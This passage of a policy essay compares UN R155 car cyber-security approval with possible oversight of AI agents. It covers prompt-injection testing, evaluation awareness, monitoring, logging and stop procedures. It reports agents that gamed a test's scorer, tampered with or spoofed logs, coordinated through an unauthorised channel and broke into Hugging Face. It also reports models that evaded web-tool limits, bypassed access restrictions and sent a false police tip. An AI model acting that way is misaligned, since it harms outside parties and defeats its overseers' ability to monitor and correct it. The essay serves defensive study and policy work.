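| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes because it assumes the same success probability p in every scenario. In practice, attacks succeed immediately in some scenarios and fail in others however often the attacker tries, which an average rate doesn't show. Repeated attempts mostly help the attacker in the scenarios between those extremes. The differences can be wide. For Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, the same system card reports no success in 200 attempts.

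Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, since each attempt can be better than the last. In the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Against several models, successes rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants reused an approach that had worked for someone else. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of a product and send the victim only the text that worked. The victim then receives one email and doesn't know how many attempts came before it.

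Adaptation also undermines the figure of 3,000 clean trials. That calculation treats the test attacks as a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but an attacker looks for attacks the sample missed. The attack success rate against CAISI's agent rose from 11 to 81 percent this way, and Gemini 4 Argon also did worse against Google's stronger attackers.

The programmer Willison (2026) commented on a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to inject instructions had failed. If those attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, they would have put p, the probability that an attack succeeds, below 0.05 percent. Willison accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but says the failures don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

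Running the same few attacks many times does not help much. If a tester runs 30 texts 100 times each without a success, the 3,000 trials reveal a lot about those 30 texts but little about others. If each text counts as one trial, almost 10 percent of similar texts could still work. Running each text only once can miss attacks that work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks, many failed the second time, even against the same model. A test therefore needs many different texts and several runs of each.

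The texts should also include attacks that have worked on other strong models. In the contest's follow-up experiment, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks only against weak models is therefore likely to overestimate how secure a stronger model is.

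### Products that recognise a test

All of this works only if a product behaves the same in a test as in use, and Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The software ran the emission controls fully only during the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

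A dishonest company could do the same with an agent, for example with software that recognises a well-known benchmark and switches on stricter filters. An honest developer can also get an inflated result by training a model on attacks that a later test happens to reuse. Gray Swan shares attacks with the developers of the models concerned so that they can make the models safer, but this makes those attacks less useful for testing them. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software but held back most of the attacks.

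A model can also suspect that it is being tested when nobody planned for it to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described how several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

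A model may consider that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. The system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a second model judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the other test results.

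A small experiment suggests that models can behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34 to 7 percent of runs. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, although it had barely cheated on most of the tasks designed to tempt models to cheat.

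Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

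A model that suspects it is being tested calls for a different response than fraud does. Somebody at Volkswagen had software written to cheat emissions tests and hid it, so investigators could look for the code and courts could punish those responsible. A model's suspicion comes from its training, and the company that sells the agent may not know about it. There may be no one to punish and no line of code to remove, so the tester has to design tests that allow for the suspicion.

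Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation. An agent that can mistake real people for part of a test may make the same mistake after deployment. These experiments concern what models do of their own accord, so they do not show how much suspicion changes the success rate of emails containing injected instructions. A model that suspects a test might well resist such emails more often, in which case hijacking tests would understate the risk.

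### A test plan for the personnel manager's assistant

The company that runs the personnel manager's assistant can divide its tests into two kinds. The carmaker's method suits limits that ordinary software enforces, such as removing outside links from answers. The tester replaces the model with a simple script that outputs forbidden links and requests, and checks that the software blocks every one. This test assumes that an email has fooled the model, so it needs no estimate of p. Because no model takes part, the result also can't be skewed by a model behaving differently under test. The tester should try each form a link can take, but has little reason to repeat each check hundreds of times.

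The model's own resistance needs the statistical approach.

| Step | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Fix | Records and freezes the agent's whole configuration, including its memory. Decides in advance what counts as a success and what result is acceptable |
| Vary | The manager's request, the place where the injected text appears, its wording and the attacker's goal. Includes attacks designed for this agent by people or models that learn from each failure |
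| Repeat | Runs each text several times, resetting the agent's memory in between |
| Report | Results for each goal and each number of attempts, with and without safeguards, along with the attackers' budget and the date |

If the model is hosted, the company may be unable to freeze it. The company can still record the version name and run a few of the same tests at the beginning and end of testing. A clear difference between the two sets of results would suggest that the developer changed something in the meantime.

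The attacker's goals should come from the threat analysis. For this assistant, they include leaking health records and giving the manager a false account number for a supplier. The tester should confirm that, with the safeguards off, the agent can perform each harmful action when its user asks for it. Without this check, an attack may fail only because the agent can't perform the action or the test is faulty. Before CAISI's staff could rely on AgentDojo's scenarios, they had to fix several bugs in them.

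Testing five goals with 60 different texts each, and running each text ten times, takes 3,000 runs. If none succeeds, the cautious conclusion, based on the 300 texts rather than the 3,000 runs, is that fewer than 1 percent of similar texts would work within ten attempts. For any single goal, with only 60 texts, the limit is about 5 percent. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that nobody tried, so the company should report the adaptive attacks separately. The useful information about those attacks is whether anyone succeeded, how long it took and what help they had.

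For severe harm, such as the loss of health records, the company could require another limit in software after a single successful attack in testing, however low the success rate. An average across all attack goals would be a poor basis for that decision because a harmless email would count as much as a stolen file.

The tester can make the agent less likely to suspect a test by using copies of real mail with the personal details replaced, which look less artificial than invented messages. The tester can also run part of the test twice, once with a line saying that it is a test, to see whether the agent behaves differently when told. If its behaviour differs, the report should not present the better result as the main one. If its behaviour stays the same, the agent may have recognised the test both times, so this check cannot rule out a problem.

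Buyers who rely on developers' tests instead will find them hard to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat reviewed what four companies had published about injection tests. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, tested in one setting against known attacks. Meta had used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection tests for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer can ask each developer for the details in the last row of the plan. It can also run a smaller test of its own, because none of the published results covers its own tools and permissions.

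## Granting, refusing and withdrawing approval

Under R155, a carmaker needs more than good test results to sell a car. A public authority must first certify the maker's cyber security management system (CSMS) and then approve each vehicle type. No authority issues equivalents for AI agents in general. The certificate could be adapted to agents with few changes. The approval is harder to adapt, because the authority has to assume that the product it examined resembles the one customers are using a month later.

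### The certificate and the approval

To get the certificate, the maker sends the authority a description of its CSMS and a signed declaration that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them. The Vehicle Certification Agency says this audit-based method is very different from the one used in conventional vehicle regulations. Its auditors interview people and read documents. The certificate is valid for at most three years. During that period, the authority may check at any time whether the maker still meets the requirements, and the maker must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance.

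The maker can then apply for approval of a vehicle type. According to UNECE's text, the application describes the vehicle's security-relevant systems, the risks, the protective measures, the tests and the supply chain. If the authority is satisfied after its document checks and sample test, the maker puts an approval mark on every vehicle of that type. The mark is a circle around the letter E and the approving country's number, such as E4 for the Netherlands. Other countries that apply R155 accept the mark without repeating the work.

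The first step suits agents fairly well, because the way a company chooses tools, grants permissions and reacts to incidents changes more slowly than the agent does. An auditor could ask the team to show how it handled the last ten tools it added, and the answers would still be informative after the next release.

### Refusal, and how authorities compare their standards

Most grounds for refusing an approval are failures by the maker to assess risks, protect against them, test, or supply enough information. The authority must also refuse if the car lets customers store or run other companies' software and the maker has not properly secured the environment for that software. This last requirement would be hard to meet for an agent that accepts outside tools, because a tool can do harm just by passing text to the model.

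R155 has no pass mark, and a maker can choose which country's authority to apply to. Without some check, the most lenient authority could set the standard for everyone. An authority must therefore upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database, DETA, at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all authorities must follow. The authority also uploads each approval with its supporting documents, and other countries can dispute it.

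The DETA database holds approvals under many UN vehicle regulations, about 153,300 from 23 authorities according to GlobalAutoRegs. No similar database exists for AI agents, which is one reason developers' prompt-injection tests are hard to compare. A shared record of test methods would show how many attempts each assessor allowed its attackers and what it counted as a success, though it would not make assessors equally strict.

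### Germany's complaint about split approvals

A maker can obtain its certificate in one country and its approvals in another. In 2023 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted guidance that authorities may recognise each other's certificates, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which the certificate and approvals came from different countries, and said this had caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority should issue both documents, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026).

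If there are two approval authorities, the one that approves the car has not audited the processes behind the risk assessment it is reading. R155 also requires the maker to report to "the Approval Authority" without specifying which of the two it means.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CSMS and SUMS*, a paper from April objected to the remedy on the grounds that a management system covers a maker's whole organisation, that the remedy would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, and that common management standards such as ISO 9001 have no such rule. The paper argued for keeping recognition voluntary and adding rules for exchanging information.

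GlobalAutoRegs' list of meeting documents names the UK as the paper's author, which may be wrong. Another list on the site shows that by 4 May the UK was sponsoring the remedy with France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The paper's objections then reappeared almost word for word in the vehicle industry's comments, OICA-CLEPA-EME's *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits*. Either the UK changed its mind within two weeks or someone else wrote the paper.

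The industry later offered a milder version. Under OICA and CLEPA's *UN R155* (2026), the approving authority could ask for more information about a CSMS that another authority had certified, and refuse approval if it did not get enough. The maker would send its reports to every authority involved. In September, OICA, CLCCR and CLEPA's *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) added that a single-authority rule would mean repeated approvals of the same system, and that the legal consequences of a challenge to a certificate were unsettled. On 3 September, a meeting of the CS/OTA Task Force (2026), the expert group that prepares changes to R155, ended without consensus. The group's parent working party, GRVA, nevertheless adopted an amended version of the proposal later that month. The final vote is due in March 2027.

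Split assessment would be normal for agents because so many companies are involved in each one, and requiring a single assessor for all those companies would be unrealistic. The industry's milder version would fit better. Whoever approves the finished agent could accept another assessor's certificate for the model, but could also demand the evidence behind it and refuse if that evidence did not arrive.

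### Withdrawal

The authority must withdraw a certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements, and may do so if the maker's regular reports or response to problems are inadequate. Approvals that depend on the certificate do not end automatically. UNECE's text treats the certificate's loss or expiry as a modification of each approval. The authority can withdraw an approval whose conditions no longer hold. It can also withdraw an approval if sample vehicles fail to comply, and must then notify the other countries.

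Approval is a permission to sell, so withdrawing it leaves cars already sold with their owners, and R155 itself gives no power to take them off the road. The provider of a hosted agent could switch off every copy within minutes. That would protect customers much better against a serious weakness, but it could also stop thousands of companies from paying invoices or answering patients. An authority for agents would therefore need milder measures than full withdrawal, such as an order to disable one tool or to require confirmation for payments while the developer works on a fix.

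### When the approved agent has changed

R155 allows an approved vehicle to change, but the maker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cyber security performance or the documents behind the approval. The authority then either accepts that the existing approval still applies or carries out a further assessment. (Software updates have their own procedure under R156.) The R155 process works as long as such modifications are fairly rare and the maker knows about all of them.

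Many agents meet neither condition. If an agent uses ten outside tools that change at the rate Bharti measured across the MCP registry, about 12 percent in 30 days, and the changes are independent, the probability that at least one tool changes in a month is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 percent. This is only a rough guide to how soon someone would need to review the agent again, since most changes are harmless and others don't appear in the registry. A hosted model may also change without notice.

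Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed that an approval based on an agent's hijacking tests can go out of date as soon as attackers get a better model, even if the agent has not changed.

Draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) covers vehicles that a second company alters, for example by turning a van into an ambulance. It requires a new approval after such a conversion unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original one remains valid. GRVA adopted an amended version in September, and WP.29 is due to consider it in March 2027. The same burden of proof would make sense when a customer adds a tool to an agent.

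GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* describes a related proposal to exempt added equipment that has negligible cyber security risk and connects only through an approved interface, as well as standard equipment that connects only for power, such as a fridge in a camper van. Copying these exemptions for AI agents would be dangerous, because the random-fact tool in the WhatsApp attack would have looked about as harmless as the exempted equipment.

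An authority could make an approval last longer by attaching it to the limits that ordinary software enforces. For the personnel manager's assistant, the approval might specify that it reads outside mail, searches her files, has no tool for sending and displays no outside links. A new model version would stay within the approval if the company reran its hijacking tests and got results above an agreed minimum. Adding a tool that can send would end the approval. Such an approval would guarantee less than a car's does, because it would limit how data can leave but not ensure that the assistant's answers are correct.

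### An audit, a set test or a recall

The UN's system relies heavily on auditing processes, and China objected to this early on. At a GRVA session in May 2022, its expert said it was difficult to base a national standard on a regulation without pass/fail criteria, according to session reports published with the minutes of the CS/OTA Task Force (2026). China also had no access to DETA, so it could not take part in reviewing other authorities' methods.

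China's two mandatory standards, GB 44495 on vehicle cyber security and GB 44496 on software updates, have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. They keep the audit of the maker's processes but add technical requirements and test methods. For instance, GB 44495 prohibits remotely reachable systems from having serious weaknesses that the maker has not dealt with more than six months after a recognised industry database published them. A tester can check for these with a scanner, without having to judge whether a risk assessment was thorough.

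The United States does not approve cars for safety before sale. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. No federal safety standard covers cybersecurity, so makers don't have to certify it. The main remedy is a recall, as it was for the Jeep.

The table applies the central method of each system to an agent whose tools or model change every week.

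| Method | Would catch | Would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of processes (UN) | A company that adds tools without reviewing them | A new model version that is easier to hijack | A large audit every three years, with reports in between |
| Set tests (China) | Known attacks that work again after a change | Attacks designed for this agent | High to design, low to repeat by machine |
| Self-certification and recall (US) | Weaknesses that have caused visible harm | Thefts that nobody notices | Little before release; the first victims bear the loss |

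Auditing a company's procedures suits frequent updates best, since a three-year certificate would cover about 156 weekly versions of an agent. But it is also the least direct check on the agent itself. A company can have excellent procedures for choosing a model even when every model available to it can be hijacked.

Fixed tests examine the agent directly, and a company could run them automatically before each release. But they reveal little about how an agent would handle new attacks, as CAISI found, and developers can train agents to pass a public test. Passing should therefore be only a minimum requirement, and the authority would have to keep replacing the attacks.

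Recalls would work faster for hosted agents than for cars, because the provider can repair every copy at once, but problems would be harder to detect. A car crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, while the victim of the attack on Copilot would have seen an ordinary-looking answer. American recall law also concerns the risk of accidents, injury and death, so an agent regulator with the same remit could not act on stolen health records.

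These methods work better together. An audit can establish that a company reruns its tests after each change, the tests can catch known attacks, and a recall power can deal with anything the tests miss.

### The law on agents in the European Union

As of December 2026, the EU has no general system of prior approval for agents, but Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits this description, although the article does not name it.

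Many agents fall outside it because their use is not high-risk. The National Law Review's summary of the stand-alone high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An assistant that ranks job applicants would qualify, but one that searches a personnel manager's mail probably would not. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which uses are high-risk, according to Paul Weiss, an American law firm.

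Article 15 does not yet apply even to high-risk agents. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

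When those dates arrive, most providers of stand-alone systems will check their own compliance. Article 43 requires an outside assessor only in limited cases, chiefly some biometric systems. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is close to approving an agent's limits in advance, although the provider will not have planned a change that a tool supplier makes without notice.

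The Cyber Resilience Act covers more products, setting security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, whether or not they use AI. It would normally cover an agent that customers install, along with the maker's remote services that the agent needs to work, but generally not an agent offered only as a website. The Act's reporting duties began in September 2026, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Most makers will again assess their own products. Products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, through which R155 applies, are exempt, so an assistant built into an approved car stays under the vehicle rules.

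The EU can act sooner against developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must already test their models for serious risks and protect them against theft, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them and to restrict or withdraw a model. This resembles American vehicle law more than R155, because the authority intervenes after the product reaches the market.

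Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that these rules were being used for the first time, against OpenAI and Anthropic, after agents under test had broken into other companies' systems. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. The incidents involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.

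Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events, and that some consider such testing exempt as research. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment but ended up in a real company's systems fits neither description neatly. Prior approval would have the same gap, since R155 also controls what a maker sells, not what happens in its laboratory.

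### Voluntary guidance, bills and lawsuits in the United States

American federal work on agent security is mostly voluntary. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry-led standards. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects it to cover security controls, testing, agents' identity and permissions, and how agents from different suppliers work together. The results will not be binding, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are often incorporated into purchasing requirements and financial supervisors' expectations.

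A second NIST project is developing overlays, which adapt the agency's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In October 2026, the project's page had an annotated outline only for the predictive AI overlay, so a company securing an agent still had to adapt the general catalogue itself.

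After the summer's break-ins, federal agencies also issued guidance on test environments. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the guidance advises developers to work with independent external auditors, adopt policies for shutting down a model or a test, and involve executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it can still release its agent.

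Congress is considering other routes. One bill covered by CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI. It would act after the event, as accident investigators do, but its findings could help everyone who runs a similar agent. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). R155 instead places the burden of proof on the maker, which must convince the authority before it sells anything.

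The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit needs no new regulator and can give access to internal documents that no auditor would see. But it may take years, and other developers could learn only roughly what they must do from a judgment about one company's test environment.

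### Arguments over prior approval

The main argument for prior approval is that it gives companies an incentive to do security work before release. That work costs money, and its benefit is that an attack does not happen. Few of the developers in Staufer and colleagues' index had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself. If a company could not sell an agent without one, its security staff would no longer have to argue for doing the evaluation when it might delay the launch. Opponents can reply that large customers can demand evidence through their purchasing rules, without a public authority. This works for a bank, but not for a small firm or for employees whose employer has connected an agent to a mailbox containing their health records.

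Control over market access also lets an authority influence suppliers. A product builder cannot force a model developer to reveal its test results, but the developer would have a reason to share them if the authority would otherwise refuse every product built on its model. The developer might stay out of the market instead. It could easily do so in a small country, but would find it harder to give up the market of a bloc that accepted one shared approval, as countries do under R155. Approval would still favour large companies, because small builders would find the fixed cost of an audit hardest to afford.

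The objection about speed is strongest for security fixes. If Microsoft had needed permission to repair Copilot, its customers would have remained exposed while an authority reviewed the request. A sensible scheme would let companies install urgent fixes at once and report them afterwards. But developers could use this exception to avoid prior approval for almost any new model version by describing it as a security improvement, so the authority would have to check a sample of these claims and penalise false ones.

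Assessors are scarce. If each weekly version of a product took two specialists a week to attack properly, assessing the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index would occupy 60 people full time, without counting any work on customers' configurations. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a few small organisations to test their models and respond to incidents. Mandatory approval would create paid work for more assessors, as it did for vehicles, and machines can repeat the routine tests. But an assessor who depends on fees from the companies it assesses has a reason to be lenient. The UN has tightened its requirements for auditors in response to the growth of process audits. GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025) records a rule that technical services auditing management systems must meet ISO/IEC 17021, the international standard for such bodies.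 This rule helps with competence and impartiality, but it does not increase the number of people who know how to hijack an agent.

The most serious objection to approval is that it can give false assurance. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The auditors saw the records that PIP prepared for them. Even without fraud, buyers could take an agent's approval to mean that it could no longer be hijacked, and give it wider permissions. Defenders of approval can answer that buyers already rely on weaker assurances, such as products advertised as able to "stop" prompt injection. An approval could at least state the model version, the permitted tools, the date and the attacks that succeeded. Buyers probably would not read that far, so the more important limits should be built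 into the software.

On balance, prior approval is most justified for agents that can cause severe and irreversible harm and have fairly stable permissions, such as those that operate machinery or release large payments. The authority can check limits on these agents that outlast the next model version, and a delay of some weeks does little harm compared with an accident. For an assistant that drafts letters and whose tools change every week, an audit of the company and a power to order repairs would probably achieve more with the same number of assessors.

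## Monitoring deployed agents and responding to incidents

A carmaker's duties under R155 continue after approval. Paragraph 7.2.2.4 requires the maker to monitor continually, including vehicles after their first registration, and to be able to detect attacks and weaknesses from vehicle data and logs. Paragraph 7.3.7 requires the vehicle type itself to have means of detecting and preventing attacks, supporting the maker's monitoring, and preserving evidence for analysing attacks, including failed ones. At least once a year, the maker reports its findings to the authority or technical service and confirms that its protective measures still work (paragraph 7.4). The authority checks the report and can order the maker to fix a measure that has stopped working.

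UNECE's text does not specify which data a car must record or for how long. Its rules are based on the assumption that the attacker is outside and the product is the victim. In 2026, however, several AI agents harmed outsiders although nobody had attacked the agents or told them to cause harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

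According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July. Each ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it, but they helped each other through an unauthorised message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). This cooperation led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their apparent motive was to find out how the scoring software worked.

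Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, but the period it chose for the outside investigators to examine ended on 13 July. Their report is therefore better evidence of how the agents behaved than of how the company responded.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which the company published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth case among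 the missed transcripts. It dated from January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months.

### A false tip to the police

Some less dramatic cases are harder to detect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says those found so far had minimal effect. It notified the government agencies involved but did not name them.

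Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police's website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A car's intrusion detection system can look for messages that a healthy car never sends. Filling in a web form, however, is an ordinary task for a browsing agent, and one short submission would not stand out by its speed or volume. This submission was harmful because its content was false and it went to a murder investigation. A monitor would have needed both facts to detect the problem.

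### What to record

Investigators need a record that lets them work back from a harmful action to its cause. The table adapts R155's duty to preserve evidence.

| Record | What it contains | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, standing instructions, fingerprints of tool descriptions, permissions, and memory at the start of the run | Whether anything had changed since testing |
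| Inputs | Every text the model received, with its source and time | Whether an outside text requested the action |
| Tool calls | The exact request, the result, and anything other software did with the model's output | What happened outside the agent |
| Access rights | The account and key used for each call | Whether the agent used access that nobody had given it |
| Human decisions | The confirmation request exactly as the user saw it, and the answer | What the person who approved the action could have known |
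| Interventions | Each block, stop and restart, and who ordered it | How quickly the company reacted |

The row on tool calls includes other software because, in EchoLeak, data left through the program that displayed Copilot's answer. A log of the model's own tool calls would not have recorded the leak.

The agent must not be able to change the log. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined were spoofed. R155's annex already lists the deletion or manipulation of event logs as a threat, though one posed by an intruder. The software that carries out the tool calls should therefore write the log and store it where the agent's keys give no access. Investigators can also compare the log with the records of the mail server or bank that received the request. A model's written explanation of its actions is worth keeping, but only as one account of what happened.

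When several agents work together, every record should include the ID of the task that started them, so that investigators can link the records. One OpenAI agent's transcript could show it reading a message, but investigators could only see that 700 agents were working on the same attack from the combined records.

According to Zorz's (2026) summary in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the US cybersecurity agency judges a logging strategy by whether people can use the logs during an attack. A company can test this by giving an investigator one email the agent sent and timing how long it takes to find every text the agent had read before sending it.

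### What should raise an alarm

Ordinary software can raise some alarms without judging the agent's purpose. It can detect a request to a forbidden website, a changed tool description, a key that does not belong to the task, or a log that has stopped arriving. The link-shortening cases show that the software must check a link's final destination as well as the address the agent requested.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning from 5 December, gives three common signs that an attack involves an agent: faster decisions, rapid changes to requests that have failed, and the use of newly discovered passwords or keys. The warning is for organisations under attack, but a company can look for the same signs in its own agents. An agent that tries five variations of a refused request may be solving a harmless formatting problem or trying to get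 around a limit, so someone should check before it tries again.

Other alarms depend on whether an action fits the task. A search for bank statements is normal if the user asked about her mortgage but suspicious if she asked about a caterer. Only a person or another model can make that judgement, and both will raise false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 300,000 runs a month, one of which is hijacked, and its monitor flags 1 percent of harmless runs. Staff would receive about 3,000 false alarms a month, or 100 a day, and would soon close them unread.

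Filtering transcripts in stages makes large reviews manageable. When Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and again found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. People would have needed about 150,000 hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each.

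METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the volume of data had led developers to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, Johnson reported. A monitoring model reads the same hostile text as the agent it watches, so an injection may fool both. A company can test its monitor by regularly planting harmful runs among the real ones and counting how many the monitor catches. It should also have people read a small random sample of the runs the monitor passed, because planted runs reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of.

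The organisation that deploys an agent can best judge whether an action fits the task. The product builder may notice that the same strange email has reached 500 customers, which no single customer can see. Each therefore needs some of the other's information, but many customers will not want the builder to read their mail. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists coordination between developers, deployers and users, monitoring, and evidence collection among the areas that need further work.

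### Who may stop an agent

A monitor's alarm is of little use when nobody authorized to act on it is available. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, reports on a 90-day FBI campaign that urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. Before deploying an agent, a company should decide who can approve such actions and write it down.

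More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it. Software could block a single action automatically, any user could halt their own task, and the security employee on duty could suspend the agent for the whole company without asking anyone. A mistaken stop delays most office work by an hour or two, while a mistaken restart may let a theft continue. US agencies recommend involving executives, which suits restarts, but waiting for an executive before stopping an agent would have given OpenAI's agents more time to act.

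Agents that provide a critical service need a different rule, because stopping them can itself do harm. A hospital that uses an agent to answer patients' messages should have staff ready to take over and rehearse the handover with them.

### How to stop an agent in the middle of a task

The best time to intervene is after the model requests an action and before the software carries it out. Anthropic now does this in its tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

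Blocking the next action does not undo earlier ones. Suppose an agent is paying 40 invoices and entering each payment in the company's accounts. Somebody stops it just after it has sent payment 17 and before it has entered it. If a new run starts from the accounts, it will pay invoice 17 again. Developers of banking software solved this problem long ago, and their methods work here:

- Before each action, the software records what it is about to do, and afterwards it records the result. An entry without a result shows staff where to check.
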